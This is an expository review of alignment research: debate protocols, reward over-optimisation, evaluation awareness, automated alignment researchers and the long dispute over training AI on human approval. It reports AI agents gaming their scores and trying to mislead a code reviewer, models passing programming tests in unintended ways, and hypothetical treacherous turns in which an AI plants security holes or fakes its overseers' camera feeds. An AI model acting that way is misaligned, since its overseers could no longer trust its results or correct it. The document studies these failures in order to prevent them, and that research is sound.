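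*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models it studied. At the best layer of every model, the classifier scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to decide how to behave. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the evaluator, in effect, considered a pass very weak evidence of alignment.

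Evaluation awareness can also weaken demonstrations of failure. A model that treats an artificial scenario as fiction might misbehave because misbehavior seems to fit the story, and behave differently in real use. Both proposers and critics therefore need tests that resemble real use, or evidence about why the model acted as it did.

### Claims that nobody can test yet

When there is no test or proof, people have to judge an argument by thinking about it. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses how well people do this. He wants to know which parts of alignment research people could safely leave to AI systems, and so which parts people can evaluate.

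Some alignment research improves a number that everyone can check, such as how often a model cheats. Other work resembles ordinary experimental science, where researchers have to interpret results but can make predictions and run further experiments. People have a good record of judging such work, as they do of checking mathematical proofs. Conceptual research, as Carlsmith calls it, has neither experiments nor formal methods to correct it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, and he considers people's record there fairly weak because they disagree so widely and for so long. He still thinks careful thought provides some evidence.

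He counts both developing and criticising alignment approaches that nobody can yet test as conceptual work. Neither a proposer nor a critic should be very confident if all they have is a persuasive account of why a method will work or fail. Experts disagree about which alignment research is any good, so a critic cannot simply appeal to the field's conclusions. Even an objection built on a theorem may depend on the conceptual claim that a future AI system will resemble the theorem's ideal agent.

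The weakness of conceptual research counts most against people who claim to be nearly certain. A critic who calls a proposal impossible is making such a claim, so they need more than a good argument that nobody has answered yet.

Carlsmith nevertheless expects conceptual work to remain necessary on the way to a safe superintelligence. People need it to decide which dangers to study and to judge, from different kinds of evidence, whether a system is safe enough. He is cautiously optimistic that they could build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that cannot be tested. They could then use those systems to run far more experiments on how to evaluate arguments. Some older arguments have already become easier to check as AI systems have improved. Researchers have begun to test claims about deception and about overseeing systems cleverer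 than their judges, which were once purely theoretical.

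## Experiments with people or weaker models in place of the capable system

Nobody can yet test human judges against a system that outthinks them in every area, so researchers use stand-ins. They have used human experts with laypeople as judges, or a language model with a weaker model as the judge. If a proposal fails such an experiment, its supporters may learn years early that it cannot work, but that depends on why it failed.

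### When a result carries upward

A company that wants a second model to review code for planted security holes could test the reviewer by hiring a skilled programmer to play the untrustworthy model. If she gets a hole past the reviewer in half of her attempts, the reviewer would presumably do no better against a more capable model, which could do whatever she did. If the reviewer catches every hole she plants, a better programmer might still get one through, so the company needs a further argument to extend the result to a stronger model. For example, it might show that the programmer had an advantage no model would have, such as a full record of how the reviewer makes its decisions.

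To draw a conclusion about the capable system from either a failure or a success in these experiments, experimenters need an assumption about what greater capability would change. That assumption is usually easier to defend after a failure, because they can investigate what caused it, whereas after a success it has to cover failures that nobody has seen.

The main exception is a failure caused by incompetence. Suppose the programmer plays the reviewer and misses half the holes because she doesn't know the programming language. A more capable reviewer would know it, so her failure is weak evidence against the method. It therefore matters whether the stand-in was attacking or defending, and whether more ability would have helped. A success can also settle a question even if it doesn't carry over to more capable systems. For example, a reviewer who reliably catches planted holes refutes a critic's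 claim that no reviewer ever could.

### Debate and its first stand-ins

In debate, both the attacker and the defender become more capable, which makes the results harder to interpret. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Both systems receive a question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They said that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

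"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point they can assess, rather than compare every destination.

Irving and colleagues also proved that in an idealised debate, where both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can reach the right answer to any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomical amount of time. For example, Alice might state how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range.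 If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong too. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that range again, and after about 40 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues tested debate using programs that had more information than the judge, rather than better reasoning. Two programs saw a whole handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. When the judge saw six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of images. The test was demanding in that the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies, and the liar had full access to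 the judge while planning its moves. However, the liar had to choose its lie in advance, and without that rule the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the time.

The result was encouraging, but neither program could lie about a pixel, whereas a debater using ordinary language can lie about almost anything. Irving and colleagues also had people argue about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater able to reveal one pixel. In these informal games they found lying extremely difficult, but they worried that human judges might believe whatever they already wanted to believe.

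### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a more serious test, in which people debated physics problems too hard for the judges. Some debates went wrong because workers hired online judged badly, apparently through inattention or poor reasoning. The researchers then accepted only judges who answered every question on a short reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

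Other failures exposed gaps in the rules. For instance, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement, so that the opponent could question the copy later. The copy would not know which meaning had since become convenient. People can't be copied, so in the human debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

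They could not fix one failure, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is wrong. Suppose Alice claims that a 2,048-bit RSA number has no prime factors smaller than itself. She divides this into two claims, that there are none below some number *X* and none above it. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number has factors, so he knows that at least one of the two claims is false. To identify a false one, he would have to make progress on factoring the number, which he cannot do.

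Barnes and Christiano doubted that this version of the trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than showing that they exist. But people could use the same trick in ordinary physics arguments, where it was much harder to recognise. To defend a false answer *F*, a debater picks a related statement *A* that has about a 50 per cent chance of being true, then claims both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these claims is false. The debater can split each of them the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an honest opponent who knows that *F* is false can say only that each claim has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being the false one.

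The judge cannot reject every long argument in which every step matters, because an honest expert may also need one. A dishonest opponent can then say that each step is probably fine but that there must be a mistake somewhere. Whether or not the argument contains a mistake, any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

More capability would not obviously help. A cleverer honest debater would see through many of the subclaims, but an equally clever opponent would choose subclaims that neither of them could settle. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano took the failure seriously as a warning about AI, even though only people had debated. When a commenter asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had done so systematically. The experiments therefore do not show how often the trick would succeed.

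Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters with limited computing power could establish any answer supported by a step-by-step argument that people could follow, however enormous the argument. They gave up this ambitious version of debate, concluding that with such debaters, people can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with the computation they have. The 2018 theorem is still correct, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

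That leaves arguments that are short, or robust in the sense that a false one must have flaws in many of its steps. If a false argument has one flaw in 1,000 steps, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If at least a tenth of the steps are flawed, 29 random checks will find a flaw about 95 per cent of the time. Many useful questions may have short or robust arguments. But Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions do not, because experts often know things from long experience that they cannot break down into steps a layperson could check.

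### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean documentation complete enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

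In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) returned to examining only a small part of the argument, but no longer required the critic to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one small enough for a person to judge directly. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, with a larger gain if the error is large, and loses if she is wrong.

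Suppose Alice has obfuscated a false claim by dividing it into four subclaims, and neither of them knows which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 75 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 75 per cent is too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the other time. On average she gains

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

She can profit only by knowing something about the subclaims that Bob's probabilities leave out, and her trick depended on her not knowing.

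Honest provers now face the difficulty. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary, and Bob dishonestly gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. Even if the errors were independent, Bob's estimates would give the whole argument only a 37 per cent chance of being correct. Yet on any step she picks, Alice can show only that Bob was wrong by one percentage point.

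Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that honest arguments are stable. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. In their example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100.

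They proved two things about a debate with *d* levels. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, honest or not, some Bob with only a limited amount of computation beyond hers can hold her average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. The second result does not require stability, so an honest Alice may lose if her argument is unstable, but a dishonest Alice still won't win on average.

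The theorem therefore answers the safety half of the obfuscated arguments problem, but debate would still reject some correct arguments, which limits its uses. The proof also assumes that training finds the good strategies it describes. The limit on Bob's computation can be high because it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten. With ρ at 4 and four levels, the difference in payoff between a successful Alice and a failed one is about one in 1,000, which may be hard to detect in a noisy training run.

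An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error. Proposers rely on proofs as much as critics do, and the proposers' proofs need checking too.

### Debate with language models

Models can now act as the debaters, though early failures were hard to interpret. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Michael and others found in 2023 that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. Anyone who had tested only GPT-4 might have rejected the method because one model argued badly. Elasky and others reported in 2026 that, without training, debate helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. If the critic cannot do that, a failed test is no evidence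 against debate between more capable systems.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested Irving's worry about people who believe what they want to. Across the experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. Before reading a debate, 41.3 per cent of the judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6 per cent did. A session with a single advocate, who might be defending either statement, made no significant difference. Debate therefore helped people correct their mistakes, but more than 40 per cent still chose the false statement, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

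Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but their own statistical test does not support this (*p* = 1.0). With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that chance could explain. Nobody had trained the debaters for this game, so the results are weak evidence of how well debaters would argue for or against the truth after training.

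Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics problems with known answers. One model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution, and a weaker model judged whether her final answer was right. The training used only the judge's verdicts, and the researchers used the known answers to measure accuracy. Without Bob, Alice soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so her reward rose while her accuracy fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when Bob took part, and Alice's accuracy held up. Her best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with Bob, 72.6 per cent without him, and 77.3 per cent when she trained on the known answers.

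This is good evidence that a critic can protect a weaker judge during training, at least on problems like these. But in early runs Bob won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting him to 150 words. They think that without some such restriction, training would probably teach the debaters to exploit the judge. A more capable critic would presumably be better at finding a judge's weaknesses, so this failure seems more likely than the success to recur with more capable systems. The experiment also didn't test obfuscated arguments, because Alice gave one solution and Bob one criticism, which left no long tree of subclaims in which to hide a flaw.

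### How far one can optimise a learned reward

Alice's rising reward and falling accuracy are an example of over-optimisation, in which pursuing an imperfect measure too hard makes the real result worse. People had described this danger for decades. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a stand-in for human judgement.

Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then optimise a language model to score well on it. Finding out when this goes wrong would require a great many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked how the large model's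 score changed.

The simplest method was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. Choosing from more answers moves the results further from what the language model would normally write. A quantity called the KL divergence measures this distance, and for best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as its square root, Gao and colleagues found that

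true score = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where the starting model scores zero on average. The constant *a* sets how quickly the score improves at first, and *b* how quickly over-optimisation catches up. The table uses invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
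| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

A verbal objection is that enough optimisation against an imperfect measure will do harm, but this doesn't specify whether "enough" means ten answers or ten million. With these numbers, a company that picks the best of 16 answers gets 90 per cent of the greatest possible benefit and stays well below the peak. The objection therefore refutes the claim that more optimisation is always better, but doesn't count against the company's modest use of the method. The curve also shows how much an improvement would help. Reducing *b* from 0.25 to 0.2 would move the peak from 147 answers to about 1,400. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller *b*.

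Gao and colleagues chose the law's form after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The curve also counts against the explanation that the small reward model was simply the true score plus well-behaved random noise. With such noise, the true score would have risen more slowly than expected but never fallen, and it did fall. Gao and colleagues thought the main reason was that optimisation produced answers unlike any the reward model had learned from.

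Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters, so their experiment missed any gap between what raters choose and what they want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that the law they found may break down for models that can, and advised caution in extrapolating it. They compared only two sizes of language model, and were surprised that the larger one did not over-optimise more.

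For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that this curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true score. A quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper never found an explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Such a law would help a company decide how many ratings to buy.

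### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the first part of a hand-over, in which AI systems do alignment research on other models. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and obedience to disguised harmful requests. The models being fixed were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

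For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and tried again. The score combined three to five tests, and a method got no credit unless it improved results on all of them. Another model checked each method's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

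The agents were optimising a measure, much as in Gao's experiments, and could have raised the score without fixing the problem, so Chen and colleagues kept one test for each failure hidden from them. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents had only one test to improve, the gains did not generalise.

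For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on every one. According to Anthropic, on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, and the people closed 20 per cent. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison.

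A smaller experiment came closer to a real hand-over, because the model doing the research was slightly weaker than the model it worked on. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on this same audit, so some of the gain may be over-optimisation.

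The results apply to current models with known failures that a test can detect. They refute the view that AI agents could not yet do useful alignment work of this kind without an experienced researcher to direct them. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help. The results do not extend to systems that might be deceiving their testers, where passing a test may be weak evidence, or to failures that nobody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect that some harder failures will appear only during days of independent work, so each attempted fix would take far longer to test than these did.

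The doubt about the hand-over was whether people could check alignment research done by AI. This study used work that tests could check, which is sensible for a first attempt but does not resolve that doubt. The researchers also know of 39 attempts, out of 1,601, in which the agents cheated. Most often the agents resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the program reviewing their proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more capable agent with the same inclination would probably be harder to catch.

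## Training on human approval: one refutation followed from 2001 to 2026

The agents that cheated in Chen and colleagues' study exploited a score that was only a stand-in for what people want. Human approval is also a stand-in, so a system trained to earn it may do so in ways nobody intended. Alignment researchers have raised this objection against very different systems for more than twenty years, and it is much stronger against some than others.

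### A machine that loves people

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made the original proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are always ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might search them for loopholes as a lawyer would. He wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more complex machines, encouraging behaviour that made people happy and discouraging behaviour that made them unhappy. The complex machines would also learn to predict and value people's future happiness.

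Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he modelled his machines on a mother who values each of her children and attends to whoever needs her most. He also thought it would be very dangerous to give such machines any values that served their own interests.

In a May 2003 mailing-list exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky argued that a euphoric drug would satisfy this design, and so would vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy expressions. The design would appear to work as long as the machine could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried. He called Hibbard's use of reinforcement "invariably fatal". In a draft book chapter three years later, he replaced the mannequins with molecular pictures of smiley faces covering the galaxy, the version most people remember.

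The objection succeeds only if all of the following are true:

- The machine chooses its actions by how much happiness its recogniser will report.
- The recogniser responds to some things that people would not count as happiness.
- The machine is able to produce those things.
- Producing them earns more than making people happy would.
- Nobody notices and corrects the machine in time.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued mainly about the recogniser.

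### Would a superintelligence mistake a smiley for a smile?

Hibbard answered in 2003 that an intelligent machine would connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends, just as a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice mattered to him, but he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley from a human face.

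In another exchange that June, Yudkowsky replied that any AI could tell the two apart, since the pictures differ. The question, he said, was whether it would *classify* them as people do, and nothing in a picture determines that. Hibbard accepted this wording but pointed out that people agree almost unanimously about what is human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if agreement reinforced its learning.

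Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* illustrates the difficulty with a story that he said might not be true. Army researchers train a neural network on 100 photographs to recognise camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classifies another 100 held-back photographs. The Pentagon then finds that it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise clouds.

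Many different rules can fit the same labelled pictures. Suppose a machine detects only whether something is smiling, whether it is alive and whether it is larger than a coin, which gives eight possible kinds of thing. Its makers label smiling people as happy, and frowning people and cars as not happy. That leaves five kinds unlabelled, so 32 (2^5) different rules fit the labels. Half of these rules classify a tiny, lifeless smile as happy. With real photographs, the number of rules that fit is far larger.

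Many rules fit the same labels, so the labels alone don't determine which rule the machine learns, but this doesn't mean it will learn a bad one. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has criticised other arguments of this kind using a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. It trained on 992 of 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the rules that fit those 992 answers are wrong on almost every other problem, yet the network also did well on problems it had not seen. Yudkowsky wrote that the choice between rules depends on how the AI generalises, so a critic needs to address how it would generalise before predicting smiling shapes.

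Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails for a simpler reason. In his 2001 design, the recogniser comes from relatively simple machines, and engineers fix it in place before the complex machine develops around it. The complex machine could distinguish a molecular smiley from a person, and the old recogniser could still reward it for making the smiley.

Hibbard had changed this part of his proposal by 2006. His first reply to the draft chapter cited a 2004 paper of his in which the machine keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. A second set of processes learns how to behave, reinforced by human happiness. Yudkowsky argued that this machine would mass-produce whatever it counted as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

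His essay also set out a version of the objection that applies even if the machine's idea of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly. Like the machine in Arbital's smile fable, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles once it is powerful enough. A commenter pointed out that the programmers' own smiles would count for little, because ten programmers who each smile 100 times a day produce fewer than four million smiles in ten years, while a machine in control of a galaxy could produce quintillions. A machine that understood this would behave well early on almost entirely so that it would be left running, which is a treacherous turn. Another commenter found the smiley faces absurd and suggested that the AI might put a drug in the water supply that left everyone deeply content.

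Hibbard conceded a similar point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), writing that the AI would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He described this as a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Hutter had discussed in 2005. He still thought the smiley argument was wrong, but called it moot now that he had admitted the true error. Hibbard gave up the proposal because of an argument about what the machine would do to people, although most of the dispute had been about what it would recognise.

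### From happy faces to ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers used to train ChatGPT and its successors, resembles Hibbard's plan in outline. Developers train a reward model to predict human approval, then train a more complex language model to score well on it. But the language models of the early 2020s met only some of the conditions the objection depends on.

Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation showed that the reward model was imperfect. But the mismatch was probably much smaller than Yudkowsky had feared, because developers usually start a reward model from a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. That model has something close to the ordinary concept of happiness before it is trained on any ratings, whereas the learner in *Magical Categories* begins with a few labelled pictures.

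These language models also had little power to create the strange cases in which the judge would go wrong. A chatbot could only write text for a rater to read. The nearest thing to a smiling shape was flattery, which can earn approval with less effort than a correct answer. Language models do flatter people, but developers could see this and train the next model differently, and the chatbot had no practical way to stop them.

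By contrast, the system in Christiano's story about human feedback does have that kind of power. In *My research methodology*, it watches through cameras and controls motors. Like the system guarding the diamond in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, it forecasts what the cameras will show, and people rate the forecasts. It then learns to predict those ratings and searches for the plan with the highest predicted rating.

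If the AI understands the world better than its raters, some plans will gain it influence without the raters being able to see how. Christiano suggests it might choose configuration files with security holes nobody could recognise, then send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. With that influence, it could make the cameras show a false scene that looks better than any real outcome. If its task were to design a computing cluster, it might corrupt the benchmarks people use to judge the cluster.

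Here the reward model could predict the raters' judgements perfectly and still reward the fake videos, because the raters are mistaken about what they are seeing. Hibbard's appeal to human consensus doesn't help, because people would agree that the fake videos looked excellent. But Christiano claimed much less than Yudkowsky had in 2003. He wrote that he did not know "if or when" this would happen.

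### Understanding human values and acting on them

By 2023, GPT-4 could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make MIRI's researchers somewhat more hopeful. He explicitly denied accusing them of having predicted that an AI would never understand human values, though many readers thought he was. The researchers' replies confirm that they had made no such prediction.

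Yudkowsky said he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought prediction was easy in theory and shaping the system's preferences was hard. The old exchanges support him. In 2006 he told Hibbard that a super-AI could easily tell a smiley from a smile. So a language model that recognises smiling shapes as a bad outcome does not refute the old objection, which was about what the machine would be motivated to do.

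Barnett's own claim was about an intermediate problem, obtaining a judge of outcomes that the makers of Hibbard's machine could consult and connect to it. They would need such a judge to build the machine safely, and he thought MIRI's researchers had expected obtaining one to be hard too. GPT-4 was already approaching the judgement of an average person, and anyone could query it. A later reviewer of Barnett's post agreed that people around 2007 had thought it impossible to extract even approximate human values safely, and that language models had since changed their minds. *Magical Categories* supports Barnett on this point, because in it Yudkowsky described the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good".

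Soares replied that human-level answers to moral questions do not identify goals that would stay safe under very strong optimisation. He recalled Yudkowsky's argument about an AI unsure whether to pursue what people value or what they rate highly. To find out, the AI could build something that looks good to people but isn't. People would rate it highly, and the AI would conclude that high ratings were the goal. A judge as good as an average person would not prevent this, because the average person would be deceived too.

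The objection also assumes that an AI trained on a score will come to pursue the score. Turner thinks this confuses two meanings of "reward". When developers train language models, reward controls how strongly training reinforces the behaviour that came before it. Suppose a model flatters the user half the time, and a flattering answer scores above average. Training might raise the chance of flattery from 50 to 51 per cent, and a score twice as far above average would raise it roughly twice as much. This can happen without the model knowing that the score exists or wanting more of it.

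This matters for actions that a model has never tried. A planner such as AIXI can predict that seizing its reward channel would yield high reward, and seize it for that reason. The training Turner describes can only strengthen behavior the model has already produced and behavior similar to it. A chatbot that has never tampered with its reward model has received no reinforcement for tampering, however much reward tampering would have yielded.

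Turner complained that Bostrom missed this distinction in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically produces systems that seek to maximise a reward signal, and concluded that it seemed an unpromising way to give an AI good values. Yet developers later relied on reinforcement learning to make GPT-4 follow instructions. Turner said the confusion had misled him too, and estimated that it had led him to spend thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking.

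His argument shows that reward need not become a model's goal, but leaves open the possibility that it will. He acknowledges that human brains learn partly from reward and that people often come to care about something closely tied to it, which he considers the best evidence for the other side. The argument also doesn't apply to Christiano's AI, because its designers built it to search for highly rated plans. It would pursue high predicted ratings even if training had given it no desire for them.

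### The Era of Experience

Two reinforcement learning researchers have since proposed systems closer to the one Hibbard imagined. David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience rather than from human examples.

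Such agents would learn from what Silver and Sutton call grounded rewards, which come from the environment and so don't depend on a person judging a plan in advance. People can be part of that environment. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could report whether a cake was tasty, how tired they felt after exercise or how much their head hurt, and the agent could use these reports to improve its recipes, fitness advice or recommended medication.

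They also propose learning at two levels, with users' feedback guiding which measurements the agent tries to improve. In Silver's example, a user asks for better health. The agent might start by trying to improve the user's resting heart rate, then take anxiety into account when the user says that it matters too. The proposal is close to Hibbard's 2004 revision, in which one process learned from people's agreement what counted as human happiness and another learned to produce it.

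The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with David Silver and Richard Sutton about where AI is heading, but not that the alignment problem is straightforward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he expects powerful AI to have more in common with MuZero than with language models. MuZero, which Silver's team published in 2019, learned to predict the consequences of moves in Go, chess and video games, and used those predictions to search for good moves. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that the old failures will return in such agents, because developers write reward functions in code and cannot simply ask for what they mean in ordinary language. He adds that an agent may also learn a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach, and that a capacity for open-ended learning will bring further problems.

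To apply the objection to the headache example, suppose the agent's reward is the drop in the pain a user reports on a scale from 0 to 10. An ordinary painkiller would take the user from 6 to 3 and earn a reward of 3. A powerful opioid would reduce the pain to 0 and earn 6, with a risk of addiction that the reward doesn't include. An agent that searches for the highest predicted reward will recommend the opioid. The opioid is much like the euphoric drug Yudkowsky described in 2003, and the agent can choose it without misclassifying anything.

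Silver and Sutton's second level is meant to correct such errors. It will work if the user notices the problem and complains while the agent still accepts correction. In this case the first reports would make matters worse, because a user who feels wonderful has nothing to complain about. A doctor or regulator who watched many users over several months would probably see the harm, and in the early years that may well be enough. But the same kind of search that finds better treatments could also find ways to influence the reports, so a superhuman agent might learn, for example, to persuade the user that the remaining pain is minor.

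The premises of the old objection therefore fit this proposal much better than they fit the chatbots of the early 2020s. A MuZero-like agent selects actions by their predicted reward, so Turner's argument is less reassuring here. The agent also acts in the world, where it can influence the measurements that determine its reward, and Silver and Sutton expect it to exceed human ability. It might also start with a weaker grasp of what humans consider a good outcome, since it would learn much less from human writing.

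The proposal still differs from Yudkowsky's machine. MuZero searched for moves inside a game, and nobody knows whether an agent trained across many real tasks would plan towards its reward signal or towards things that usually came with reward, such as users' wellbeing. Developers could also use a language model to judge outcomes by written instructions. That would partly answer Byrnes's complaint about code, but the agent might over-optimise the judge, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

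### Agents that exploit their scoring

Evidence from real models has made the objection harder to dismiss as speculation. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, both released in early 2025, became known for passing programming tests in ways their developers had not intended. The models usually had enough information to infer that the user wanted working code, so their behavior is a small-scale example of Yudkowsky's distinction between understanding a goal and acting on it.

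A commenter on Byrnes's post drew a more hopeful lesson from the same two models. An agent that cheats on its tests is not much use to customers, so companies might have to solve the problem before they can build extremely capable systems. The commenter leaned towards this view but admitted they could easily change their mind. Commercial pressure rewards companies for fixing cheating that customers can see, but it is much weaker against an agent that satisfies customers by misleading them, as in Christiano's story.

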